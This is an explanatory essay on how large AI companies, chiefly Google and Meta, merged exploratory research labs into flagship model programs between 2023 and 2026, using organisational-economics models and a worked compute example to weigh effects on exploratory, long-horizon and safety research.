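# How AI companies merged their exploratory research groups into flagship model programs, and what became of the research

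## The research groups, the model programs and the moves between them

For about a decade before 2023, several large technology companies paid for AI laboratories whose researchers mostly chose their own problems. Separate teams worked on the board game Go, protein structure and translation, and each tended to build its own software. Many of those researchers now work on a single large general-purpose model, or compete with that work for staff and processor time. Google merged its two AI laboratories. Meta made cuts to its research lab while building a "superintelligence" unit alongside it, and Microsoft and OpenAI merged specialist teams (groups that work on one problem, such as robotics) into larger ones. *谷歌诺奖团队解散，大厂AI研究体系为何集体进入大洗牌？* (覃, 2026) describes similar changes in China, where Alibaba and Tencent rearranged their laboratories around a foundation model instead of separate research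 directions.

A company's flagship model program is the group and budget that build its main general-purpose model, such as Gemini at Google. Consolidation means moving research groups under the leadership, budget or goals of that program. Much of what is transferred is compute, the processor time available for training and running models, which every large lab rations. Whether consolidation harms research depends on the kind of research and on what would have happened to it otherwise, which is much harder to find out.

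### The laboratories

Google Brain started in 2011, and Google funded it as part of its research division. Its researchers were largely free to choose their topics and published many papers, but they worked close to the company's engineers and their work often reached products. In 2017, researchers at Brain and elsewhere in the division developed the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current chatbots.

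DeepMind was founded in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Google's parent, Alphabet, covered its costs and for years reported them under "Other Bets", an accounting category for investments with less immediate impact. People inside the company typically saw DeepMind as a place for ideas that might have no direct use in Google's products, according to *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023). DeepMind's best-known result is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shape of proteins. It won Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

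Mark Zuckerberg and the computer scientist Yann LeCun founded FAIR (Fundamental AI Research) at Facebook, now Meta, in December 2013. In *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say* (Goldman, 2025), a former FAIR researcher said that staff could pitch a project in robotics, computer vision or speech to their manager "and just do it". FAIR built the first Llama, a freely available language model that could rival those of the leading companies, and released it in February 2023. A product group took over the work after Llama 2.

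Microsoft set up Microsoft Research in 1991 and has since funded it as a broad computer science institute whose staff publish much as university researchers do. Its best-known AI result is the residual network of 2015, a design that made it practical to train neural networks more than a hundred layers deep.

### Exploratory, long-horizon and safety research

Exploratory research is work on ideas that might not work and that no current product depends on. One example is DQN, an early DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen. Nobody could be sure the method would work, and Google sold nothing that needed it.

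Long-horizon research is work expected to produce useful results only after several model generations or years. One example is LeCun's goal of "advanced machine intelligence", meaning a machine that understands the world, reasons, plans and learns as efficiently as animals and humans do. LeCun doubts that today's language models will ever lead to such a machine.

Safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended and on measuring and limiting the harm they could do. One common form is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses before other people do.

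A single project can be safety research, exploratory and long-horizon at once. For example, how people might supervise an AI system more capable than themselves is a safety question with an uncertain answer that may not be needed for years. Other projects fit only one category. Red-teaming next month's release is safety research with a short horizon and a fairly predictable method. A new training trick that a researcher can try in two weeks is exploratory but not long-horizon. Designing a drug with a protein model that already works takes many years, but there is no longer much uncertainty about the model itself.

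One reorganization can help some safety work and hurt the rest. In April 2024 Google moved its Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind. In *Building for our AI future*, its chief executive, Pichai, explained that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". This plausibly helps red-teaming, because embedded safety staff, who work within model-building teams and report to their leaders, can see a problem while there is still time to fix it. It is less clear that they will get time to study a problem that won't arise in any model for five years. A separate safety team, with its own leader and budget, has more room for such work but may hear about decisions late.

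### Four kinds of move

Merging two labs puts them under one head and one set of priorities. The clearest case is Google DeepMind, whose creation Pichai and Hassabis announced in April 2023 in *Google DeepMind*. Hassabis took charge of the combined unit, and Jeff Dean, until then the head of Google's AI research, became chief scientist. The parts of Google Research that worked on algorithms, quantum computing, health and climate stayed outside the unit. The merger also created a Scientific Board to oversee the direction of research. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) promised to draw its members from across the merged organisations.

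A company can also keep a lab's name and staff but place it under a product leader. Outsiders easily miss this kind of move because it need not involve immediate job losses, but it changes who approves the lab's budget and how its success is judged. Meta did this in January 2024, when it put FAIR into one group with its generative AI product team, and made a similar move in June 2025. Goldman (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* that FAIR, the product teams and the "foundations" teams all went into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data-labelling company Scale AI. "Product leader" fits Wang only loosely, because he soon also ran TBD Lab, the group that builds Meta's main models. Goldman (2025) pointed out that same month, in *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with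 Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*, that FAIR had never claimed to be pursuing superintelligence. By August, according to The American Bazaar, Wang was describing FAIR as an "innovation engine" that would feed its research directly to TBD Lab.

When a company absorbs a whole team, the members, their manager and usually their projects move together to a new parent. Google moved both model builders from Google Research and product staff into Google DeepMind. Digital Watch's *Google merges Gemini with DeepMind* covers the transfer of the team behind the Gemini app, which Pichai justified as a way to get faster feedback between the model and its users. Enough of these transfers change the lab that receives them. By December 2026, going by the list of recent releases in 凤凰网科技's *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026), Google DeepMind's output ranged from foundation models to developer documentation,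 voice cloning and video editing.

When a company dissolves a team and reassigns its members, it keeps most of the people and their skills, but the team's shared agenda may be lost because nobody still has the job of deciding what the group should try next. Google DeepMind broke up its AlphaFold team in this way. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that members moved to projects built around Gemini, enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, and to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Almost a quarter of the researchers had left Google DeepMind altogether.

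Job cuts are separate from moves between groups, though they can follow one. Axios reported in *Exclusive: Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) that Meta cut roughly 600 positions in October 2025, including some at FAIR, but exempted TBD Lab.

| Date | Company | What happened | Type of move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | Google | Brain and DeepMind become Google DeepMind | Merging two labs |
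| 2023 | Alibaba | Language and vision teams leave the DAMO Academy for Tongyi Lab, home of the Qwen models | Absorbing teams whole |
| January 2024 | Meta | FAIR joins the generative AI product team in one group | Placing a lab under a product leader |
| April 2024 | Google | Model-building and Responsible AI teams leave Google Research for Google DeepMind | Absorbing teams whole |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | The Superalignment team, which studied the control of future superhuman systems, ends | Dissolving a team |
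| October 2024 | Google | The Gemini app team joins Google DeepMind | Absorbing a team whole |
| 2025 | Google | The team behind AI Studio and the Gemini developer interface joins Google DeepMind | Absorbing a team whole |
| June 2025 | Meta | FAIR enters Meta Superintelligence Labs under Wang | Placing a lab under a product leader (loosely) |
| August 2025 | Meta | The AGI Foundations team ends; FAIR is to supply TBD Lab | Dissolving a team |
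| October 2025 | Meta | About 600 jobs go, including some at FAIR | Job cuts |
| March 2026 | Tencent | AI Lab closes; staff go to the language model department and a centre for work with universities | Dissolving a team |
| July 2026 | Google | News breaks that the AlphaFold team has ended | Dissolving a team |
| August 2026 | Google | Hassabis hands over daily control of Google DeepMind; some teams leave for corporate Google | Placing a lab under a product leader (loosely) |

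The evidence behind these rows varies. Google published its own memos for April 2023, April 2024 and August 2026. In the latest, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) put Gemini development, frontier research and the Gemini app under Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai. The only sources for the claim that some teams were leaving for corporate Google are two unnamed people cited in *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times. Most of the detail on Meta comes from internal memos that reporters obtained. For instance, Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence* relays Bloomberg's account of the August 2025 memo. 覃, who relied partly on unnamed insiders, is the source for Alibaba, Tencent and the dates of Google's transfers in late 2024 and 2025.

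### Why an effect is hard to establish

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google declared an internal "code red" within weeks and merged its labs less than five months later. The cost of competing also rose steeply, with Meta alone planning to spend up to $65 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. The series of reorganizations therefore coincided with both the arrival of a new and very successful kind of product and a jump in the price of training.

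Suppose a lab published half as many robotics papers in 2025 as in 2022. Its researchers may have switched to language models because these had become the most interesting thing in the field. The flagship model may have used up the compute, which could have happened without a reorganisation. Or a new boss may have cancelled the robotics work. A before-and-after comparison measures only the combined effect of all three, so it can't show how much each contributed.

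The research groups were also changing before these moves. Meta had already put FAIR in its virtual reality division by 2022, and many researchers left because of it. More than half of the 14 researchers who wrote the first Llama paper left within six months of its publication in February 2023, reportedly after a fight over compute with another research team. The January 2024 move came later, so it can't have caused their departures. The Business Times describes DeepMind's autonomy as eroding since Google bought it in 2014.

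Poor results can also lead to reorganization. An engineer at Google DeepMind told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that Google's usual answer to serious underperformance is "a huge reorg", along with a reallocation of compute. If companies reorganize at their low points, some recovery will tend to follow whatever they do, and the reorganization will get the credit. How successful a merger looks also depends on when one judges it. In April 2024 Pichai wrote that the Brain–DeepMind merger had helped accelerate Gemini. In November 2025 Gemini 3 briefly led the field, by August 2026 its successor had missed three release dates, and by December Google was releasing Gemini 4 models in quick succession.

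There is no obvious lab that was similar to the consolidated ones but left alone, which would allow a comparison. A former FAIR researcher told Goldman that the push into generative AI was happening across the industry. Companies like Anthropic organised themselves around a model from the start, so they have no earlier period to compare. The dates in the table help a little. Google merged its labs nine months before Meta put FAIR in with a product team, and Tencent kept its AI Lab until 2026. If exploratory work declined at each company soon after its own move, rather than at all of them at once, the shared shock of ChatGPT would be a weaker explanation. But these are a handful of firms that watch and copy each other, so the timing alone could never be strong evidence.

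### What would count as evidence

Staff movements are the easiest thing to observe, but while they show who left and often where they went, they seldom show why. Employees who spoke to Nolan attributed the departures from Google DeepMind to rivals' offers, frustration at being behind, and the hope of getting rich on shares in labs about to go public. Only the frustration has much to do with how the company runs its research, and a reorganization might relieve it as easily as cause it. Fortune (2025) covered LeCun's reported departure from Meta in the context of sweeping changes to the company's AI strategy. Those changes may have contributed, but LeCun had also disagreed for years with the industry's bet on language models.

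Compute would be the best measure of whether a project survived, since a project that loses its processors has in effect ended, even if it keeps its staff. But companies guard compute figures more closely than any other measure. Former employees say FAIR got less compute than the generative AI teams, which Meta would neither confirm nor deny. Both sides have a stake in how this is told, and there are no published figures to check.

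Papers are public and easy to count, but the count also depends on publication review, a company's internal process for deciding whether and when a paper may appear. If a company tightens its review, the count falls even if its researchers are working on the same things as before.

The strongest evidence that a move harmed a line of research would be that the line had staff and compute, lost them soon after the move, had not yet reached its goal, and did not continue elsewhere. AlphaFold meets only some of these conditions. Its team is gone, but Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* argues that the system had largely achieved its purpose and that researchers outside DeepMind were already continuing the work.

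Research lines can also continue in an altered form, which makes them harder to classify. Google DeepMind still works on weather, mathematics, robotics and the life sciences, but 覃 notes that these projects increasingly share Gemini as their base. Any list would count a robotics project rebuilt on Gemini as continued, even though its researchers may have given up looking for a very different way to teach robots. If nobody had started that search, there would be no departures, cancelled budgets or missing papers to show what was lost.

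## Why firms pool research into one model program

Before Google merged its laboratories, Brain and DeepMind were each building large language models. Jeff Dean thought this was silly, and argued in a half-page memo that the company was splitting its best ideas and its compute between teams that barely collaborated. He recalled the memo in a 2026 conversation with three other leaders of the Gemini project. The full exchange is in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*.

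### The case for pooling

A firm that divides its training budget among ten teams gets ten small models, which mostly learn the same things and are all worse than one large model would have been. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated the effect of training compute using 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. A tenfold increase in compute multiplied a model's odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by about 2.2. So if a large model got 70% of the questions right, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would get about 51%.

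But final training runs use only a small part of a lab's compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final runs behind its released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work, which a firm could in principle divide among independent teams. The case for pooling therefore depends on whether experiments also go better in one program.

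Many AI firms probably pool their research into one model program. A new training method is worth adopting only if it improves on the firm's best existing recipe, so a researcher needs that recipe as a baseline to test against. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, former Microsoft researcher John Langford (2026) argues that one person can rarely assemble a strong enough baseline or finish before a larger group does.

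Weak baselines are a problem because improvements overlap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without well-known improvements of the past decade. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that a modern model should be 21.7 times as efficient with compute as an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9. A method that looks good on an old model may therefore add almost nothing to a current one, and people who can use the flagship model's code are best placed to find out.

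Independent groups also repeat each other's engineering. Each needs a pipeline, the software that prepares data, trains a model and tests it. Building a good one takes a lot of skilled work, and Langford knew of at least four attempts inside Microsoft. In the April 2024 memo, Pichai gave faster decisions and "smarter compute allocation" as reasons for unifying Google's machine-learning infrastructure.

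Finally, a firm can forecast the results of more compute much better than the results of more research. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the startup Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that companies love scaling because it is a very low-risk way to invest, whereas funding research means telling people to go away and come up with something.

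The models released so far seem to support this preference. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold for the top models over the period they studied. Technical improvements shared across the field were worth a factor of 7.5. Ideas also mattered, because these models were transformers, and LSTMs would have achieved much less with the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Still, a manager setting next year's budget can estimate the return on more processors but not when the next advance like the transformer will arrive.

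### Exploration and exploitation

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), the organization theorist James March gave the standard account of why firms drift towards the more predictable option. He used "exploration" for experimenting with new alternatives and "exploitation" for refining and extending what an organization can already do. Adding data and compute to a recipe that works is exploitation, while looking for a different recipe is exploration. An organization needs both, but they compete for the same money and people.

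Exploitation gives quick, clear results in the part of the organization that did the work. Exploration often fails, and when it succeeds the benefits tend to come late and in some other part of the organization. So an organization that does more of whatever has worked will move resources into exploitation, get better at it, and find it still more rewarding, even if nobody decides against exploration. A firm can even become so practised at an inferior method that it never takes up a better one.

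Something like this may be happening at Google. In the 2026 conversation, one of Gemini's leaders had hoped for more progress by now on models with a less rigid structure. In The Transcript Desk's version, the reply was that the idea could still be interesting but the team wasn't pursuing it yet: "What we are doing seems to be working quite well." This may be the right decision, but people would give the same reason for a wrong one.

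March also simulated an organization of 50 people who hold beliefs about 30 yes-or-no facts, with a "code" that stores the official view. People gradually adopt the code's beliefs, while the code is updated from the beliefs of people who are right more often than it is. The organization ends up knowing more when people adopt the code slowly, because only those who still disagree with the code can improve it. Moderate staff turnover also helps if newcomers conform quickly. In a merged lab, researchers might similarly adopt the common view before their colleagues have learned what they were right about. This simple model shows that the mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is in a real lab.

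Another model in the same paper deals with races. Against a single rival, only a firm's average performance matters. When many rivals compete to come first, the spread of the firm's possible results also matters, and it matters more as the number of rivals grows. Several independent projects will probably do worse on average than one coordinated effort, but they are more likely to produce something exceptional.

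This suggests that a firm behind in a crowded race should gamble on independent projects. Google merged its labs instead, and Alba and Love described the merger as the company's latest move to avoid falling behind. One explanation is that pooling raised the expected quality of Google's AI model enough to outweigh the loss of variety. Another is that Google cared more about avoiding a bad result than about coming first. In March's model, variability hurts a firm that mainly wants to avoid finishing near the bottom.

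### Tolerating early failure

Researchers also respond to how their employer treats failure. Manso (2011) analysed this in *Motivating Innovation* with a two-period model. In each period a worker can shirk, use a conventional method with a known chance of success, or try a new method whose chance of success is unknown. The new method looks worse at the start, but one success would make it look better than the conventional method, and after a failure the worker can switch back.

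Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the conventional method works half the time and a first success with the new method would raise its estimated chance of working to 80%. Using the conventional method twice gives one success on average. Trying the new method first, and returning to the conventional one if it fails, gives more than one on average if the new method's initial chance is above about 38%. The new method can therefore be worth trying even when it is less likely to work the first time.

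The employer in the model sees results but can't see which method the worker used. Paying for success in the first period would discourage exploration, since the conventional method is the surest way to earn that money. The best contract for exploration pays nothing for early success and rewards later success. If the new method is risky enough, the contract also pays for early failure, because failure then suggests that the worker tried something new. A worker who fails first and then succeeds earns more than one who does the reverse.

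This works only if the worker believes the employer will keep its promise. After a project fails, the employer may prefer to cut its losses, and a worker who expects this has a reason to avoid risk from the start. Manso shows that a series of short-term contracts motivates exploitation as well as a long-term contract does, but motivates exploration less well. The threat of dismissal discourages shirking, but it also pushes people towards methods they know will work.

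Employees may not believe a promise to tolerate failure, even an explicit one. Manso describes a team at Bank of America that tested new services in 25 branches. The bank set a target failure rate of 30% to encourage the team to take risks, but only 10% of its experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader worried that with too many failures "we just won't be accepted".

Consolidation could discourage exploration even without cutting its budget. If a lab's new head has to deliver a model every few months, researchers may doubt that anyone will forgive a two-year project that fails, whatever the head has said. Manso cites a laboratory experiment in which pay that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success encouraged innovation. It is less clear how much a pay scheme can encourage innovation among researchers whom rival companies are trying to hire.

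### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A firm devotes 10% of its compute for one model generation to an idea with a 10% chance of working. If the idea works, it doubles the effective compute of later generations, meaning that each performs as if the firm had trained it with twice as much compute. Doublings are a convenient unit because each one improves a model by roughly the same amount, at least by Mertens and colleagues' scoring method.

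The firm trains its current model on the remaining 90%, so it loses log2(1/0.9) = 0.152 doublings. In return, it has a 10% chance of gaining one doubling in every later generation that uses the idea. Suppose there are four such generations, and the firm values each generation at 0.8 times the one before. The expected gain is 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.410) = 0.236 doublings, which is more than the loss, so exploring is worthwhile. If there were only one such generation, the expected gain would be 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 doublings, and exploring wouldn't be worthwhile.

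| Later generations that count | Expected gain (doublings) | Cost (doublings) | Break-even chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.152 | 19% |
| 2 | 0.144 | 0.152 | 10.6% |
| 3 | 0.195 | 0.152 | 7.8% |
| 4 | 0.236 | 0.152 | 6.4% |

The idea is equally good in every row of the table; only the time horizon differs. A manager whose job depends on the next release has the horizon in the top row.

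Fast copying by rivals has the same effect if the firm values its lead. Once every competitor has the idea, it no longer gives anyone an advantage, so a firm whose rivals catch up after one generation is also in the top row. Even a lead of two generations is slightly too short here. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to become widely available in less than a year. Some know-how probably spreads more slowly, since Mertens and colleagues found large differences between companies in how efficiently they use compute. A firm loses less when others copy its idea if it values its model's quality regardless of its lead, for instance because it uses the model in its search engine.

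The example assumes a single idea. Suppose instead that the firm backs several at once, each with 10% of its compute and a 10% chance of success, and that their gains add up. The expected net gain rises from 0.084 doublings with one idea to 0.208 with four. A fifth would lower it, because each further 10% takes a larger share of the remaining flagship budget. If the ideas are alternative solutions to the same problem, so that a second success adds nothing, the firm should stop at two. Assuming a doubling is also optimistic, since most of the single changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave less. A 10% chance of a 1.4-fold improvement would be worth only about 0.12 doublings over four generations, less than the flagship loses by giving up 10% of the firm's compute.

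The size of the trial matters even more. If a convincing trial takes 1% of the firm's compute instead of 10%, the break-even chance over four generations falls from 6.4% to 0.6%. If it takes 30%, the chance rises to 22%. Even the 10% trial in the original example would be very large at today's leading labs. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and a tenth of that, about $5 billion, is as much as its entire research and development compute for 2024.

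Sutskever thinks that convincing trials can take fairly little compute. In the interview with Patel, he pointed out that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 processors of the kind available in 2017. Patel replied that the transformer caught on only after people had confirmed it at larger and larger scales, and asked how a lab with 50 ideas and less compute would know which one was the next transformer. Sutskever answered that SSI has enough compute, partly because larger companies use so much of theirs to serve customers.

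Gundlach and colleagues' results give some support to Patel's worry. A small trial of the transformer would have shown a much smaller advantage than it has at scale. Small experiments also led researchers to an influential but mistaken early rule for how much data a model of a given size needs. Dean describes a natural compromise at Gemini, where many people run small experiments and the team combines the promising ones. This uses little compute, but it will tend to miss ideas that look ordinary when small and become valuable only when large. A firm that skips the small test and puts an unproven idea straight into its flagship run takes a bigger risk as the runs grow, which is why Epoch AI suggests that the richest labs might stick to proven methods.

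The calculation also treats 0.152 doublings as the whole possible loss, which would be wrong if a slightly worse model lost the firm customers and then part of its budget. If falling behind halved the firm's compute for the next four generations, the loss would be 2.36 doublings. Exploring would then no longer be worthwhile if it raised the chance of this outcome by more than 3.6 percentage points. In a close race, this risk could easily decide whether the firm explores. A firm that is already well behind, and that rivals can outspend, has less to lose and may have no other way to catch up.

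### The coordination-autonomy dilemma

A firm also has to decide where to place its exploratory teams. The closest evidence comes from large companies that buy small technology firms. The buyer needs to coordinate with the small firm to make their technologies work together, but it also needs to give the small firm enough autonomy to keep inventing.

*Organizing for Innovation* (Puranam, Singh and Zollo, 2006) studied this coordination-autonomy dilemma by measuring how soon the purchased firms launched new products. Absorbing a firm into the buyer's structure slowed launches if the firm had launched nothing before the purchase. It also slowed launches at every kind of firm just after the deal, but these effects disappeared as the firm's work matured. The Farrell Center's *Maximizing the benefit from technology-based acquisitions*, a Penn State research note on the study, advises buyers to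 leave a firm alone while it is exploring and later to integrate it promptly rather than gradually.

Puranam, Singh and Chaudhuri (2009), in *Integrating Acquired Capabilities*, argue that whether buyers integrate a firm they have acquired depends on how closely the two sides' work is connected. Integration weakens the link between effort and reward and disrupts routines. But people who share procedures, goals and a boss can predict what their colleagues will do, which is most useful when each team's work depends on the other's. In 207 acquisitions by 49 makers of computing hardware, buyers were more likely to integrate a firm bought for a component than one bought for a standalone product. This tendency was weaker when the two sides already had a lot of knowledge in common, since they could then coordinate without integrating.

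A new training method resembles a component because it is of little use until it works inside a large model, while a system that predicts protein structures is closer to a standalone product. By this reasoning, Google had a good case for merging the people who were building rival language models, and a much weaker one for moving its protein researchers into the same program. But this is only an analogy, since a lab that a company has owned for a decade differs from a newly bought startup, and product launches are a poor measure of a group that mainly produces papers.

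### What to expect for each kind of research

If the case for pooling is right, exploratory research should survive wherever researchers can test an idea with few resources and add it to the flagship model. It may go faster there because the baselines are better. It should shrink where success would mean replacing the flagship's basic design or making something that would not help the flagship.

The theories differ on timing. March's account implies a slow decline over the years after a merger, even under leaders who value exploration. The acquisition research suggests a sharper loss soon after the merger, which later fades and is worst for teams with no finished work. In Manso's model, the date of the merger matters less than whether researchers still believe it is safe to fail.

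Nearly all these arguments count against long-horizon research. Its results come after the manager's next review, and perhaps after the manager has left, and rivals have more time to hear about it. It should last longest where someone can credibly promise funding over several model generations. Firms could also try to lengthen their lead by keeping results secret, so consolidation and tighter publication review may well go together.

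The worked example gives safety research no value, because making a model safer does not add any doublings. A firm will pay for safety work if it expects unsafe behaviour to delay a release or drive customers away. This incentive favours red-teaming and other work on the current model. Research on supervising much more capable systems has the same weaknesses as other long-horizon work, and its success is harder to judge because firms will not be able to test it in a product for years.

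Copying should deter safety research less, however. A firm may lose little if a rival adopts its safety method, and may even benefit, because an accident at one company could bring stricter rules for all of them. Firms should therefore be more willing to publish safety methods than methods for making models powerful, except where the same method does both.

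## Google: merging Brain and DeepMind under the Gemini program

Google was the first of these companies to merge its laboratories, so it has the longest record for checking those expectations. Control over what researchers worked on has since changed hands more than once, and the official announcement often came well afterward.

### Two labs and a failed bid for autonomy

Before 2023, Brain and DeepMind chose projects differently. At Brain, part of the research division that Jeff Dean ran, most ideas came from individual researchers who persuaded colleagues to join them. At DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and a few other leaders picked ambitious goals, such as beating the world's best Go players, and built teams around them.

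DeepMind's staff still had a lot of freedom. In *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* (Smith, 2023), Sid Jayakumar, who worked there for seven years, says the lab had asked senior researchers to "replicate an academic setting within industry". Another former employee recalled an early premise that staff would only do research and wouldn't have to make money.

Each lab set its own agenda, but Google controlled the money, and DeepMind's founders wanted a firmer guarantee of independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the lab's senior managers had spent years negotiating with Google for an independent legal structure, possibly the kind nonprofit groups use. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021. In practice the lab could still set its own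 agenda, but Google could take that freedom away.

Alphabet made a small move in that direction in February 2023, when it announced that it would count DeepMind among its corporate costs from that year on, instead of under "Other Bets". Alba and Love reported that Alphabet said it was making the change because DeepMind's technology was going into its other businesses. The merger followed two months later.

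### The April 2023 merger

Pichai publicly justified the merger by saying that one focused team with Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Dean made the same argument in the memo about Google's scattered language-model projects, though Dean lost a department in the merger. Two unnamed people told Alba and Love that Dean would leave management, report to Pichai as chief scientist, and help both research units develop new AI systems without overseeing large teams. Dean then became one of Gemini's two original technical leads, alongside Oriol Vinyals from DeepMind, which gave Dean a large say in how Google built the model but not in what its other researchers did.

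James Manyika, a senior vice president, took over the rest of Google Research, including its work on privacy, security and, for one more year, responsible AI. Researchers in these fields still had a leader who was not also responsible for delivering Gemini.

DeepMind's founder, Hassabis, ran the merged unit, which kept DeepMind's name and dropped Brain's, but he now had to compete commercially as well as run a research lab. Silicon UK's *Google Consolidates DeepMind And AI Research Teams* (2024) describes the merger as the end of DeepMind as an independent unit. A former DeepMind research engineer told Smith that AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) might be the most profitable product ever, and that it was no longer certain Google would build it first.

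### More teams for Hassabis, more control for Kavukcuoglu

In April 2024 Pichai moved the remaining model-building teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind. "All of this work will now sit in Google DeepMind," he wrote in a memo quoted by Silicon UK. A researcher in Manyika's division could still invent a new training method, but would need Google DeepMind to try it in a flagship model.

Google then moved product teams into DeepMind. The Gemini app team moved in October 2024, followed by the teams behind AI Studio and the Gemini Developer API, which outside programmers use to build on Google's models. Logan Kilpatrick, their product lead, announced the second move on January 9, 2025, and said it would "accelerate the research to developer pipeline". The teams' mission stayed the same, according to Neowin (2025).

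Each transfer formally gave Hassabis more authority, which he may have wanted. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, reports that Hassabis demanded more control after a "fiasco" with Gemini's image generator in 2024, and got it. But running the Gemini app also made the lab responsible for keeping it competitive and meeting the needs of its users, who numbered more than 950 million a month by August 2026.

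*Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), a Reuters report, cites two people who said Hassabis handed the daily running of Gemini to deputies shortly after getting the model started in 2023. One of those deputies was Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer. Five people said he took over supervising Gemini's development more than a year before the August 2026 announcement.

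In 2025 Pichai also made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, to build Gemini into the company's products. Kavukcuoglu moved from London to Google's headquarters in California and began reporting to Pichai, according to 智东西's *谷歌大调整内幕* (2026), a Chinese account of the same Reuters report. Constantin adds that Kavukcuoglu continued to report to Hassabis until August 2026, so he seems to have reported to both men for about a year. Four of Cai's sources said that some other DeepMind leaders lost influence in this period.

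Kavukcuoglu had experience in both research and products. Kavukcuoglu started DeepMind's deep learning team and led the work on DQN, the Atari-playing program, and on WaveNet, which generates speech. People inside Google also considered Kavukcuoglu good at turning research into products, and before the move to California Kavukcuoglu had been DeepMind's main contact with Google's cloud business. The job had changed, because the person with the most say over Gemini's direction now also had to get it into everything Google sold.

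Hassabis seemed content with the arrangement at the start of 2026. 肖圆 (2026), in *谷歌AI人事动荡*, recalls a Fortune interview in which Hassabis said it had taken a year to a year and a half to make DeepMind work as the "engine room" of Google. DeepMind would build the engine and the other divisions would use it. A lab in that role can decide how the engine works but has much less freedom to build something else.

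### Brin, the late flagship and the August overhaul

In April 2026, after Anthropic had released a preview of its Claude Mythos model, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who holds no executive title at the company, told hundreds of employees at a town hall that Google DeepMind had to move faster. Over several months, he urged key AI staff to commit fully to Gemini. One person told Cai that Brin used his implicit power as a co-founder to steer resources towards particular areas, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help.

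This last goal suggests that going "all in on Gemini" did not entirely mean giving up exploratory research. Nobody knows whether recursive self-improvement will work as its supporters hope, and if it does, it could change far more than the next release. But the push came from a founder outside the formal chain of command, not from researchers choosing their own problems.

Google had planned to release its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June. By August it was about two months late, and internal tests showed it still trailed rivals in areas such as coding. 智东西 relays that four people blamed a shortage of compute for training, disagreements among Gemini's several leaders, and slow decisions and releases. Two said the disagreements over resources had left areas including coding without enough investment before coding's importance became clear.

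The 2023 merger was meant to solve these problems. It ended the duplication between two language-model programs, but people inside the single program then had to argue over the same chips. The neglected area was a central commercial use of the model, not a distant scientific question. A flagship program can evidently misjudge its priorities even with first claim on a company's resources.

On August 5, 2026, Google announced that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and that Kavukcuoglu would run the lab as a senior vice president. Nolan (2026) notes in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu did not inherit the chief executive title. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on the lab's major decisions. Hassabis would keep advising on models and research, according to Free Press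 Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*.

Hassabis explained the change by saying he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture" as AGI came close, according to ANI's *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role* (2026). Another explanation is that Google's executives wanted somebody more commercial. 财联社's *谷歌AI急了！从创始人下场督战到DeepMind大洗牌，Gemini能否实现突围？* (2026) mentions reports that they were dissatisfied with how little attention he paid to business needs. Reuters found in 2025 that Hassabis had worked against some efforts that could have brought Alphabet new revenue, though allies inside Google denied that he neglected the business. Both explanations could be true. Hassabis had been withdrawing from daily management for some time, which suggests that the August change mostly formalized an existing division of power.

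At a staff meeting the next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said that day-to-day work would stay the same, but that several teams would leave the lab and report to corporate Google. The change made some employees worry about the lab's independence. According to two of Cai's sources, the teams were nontechnical.

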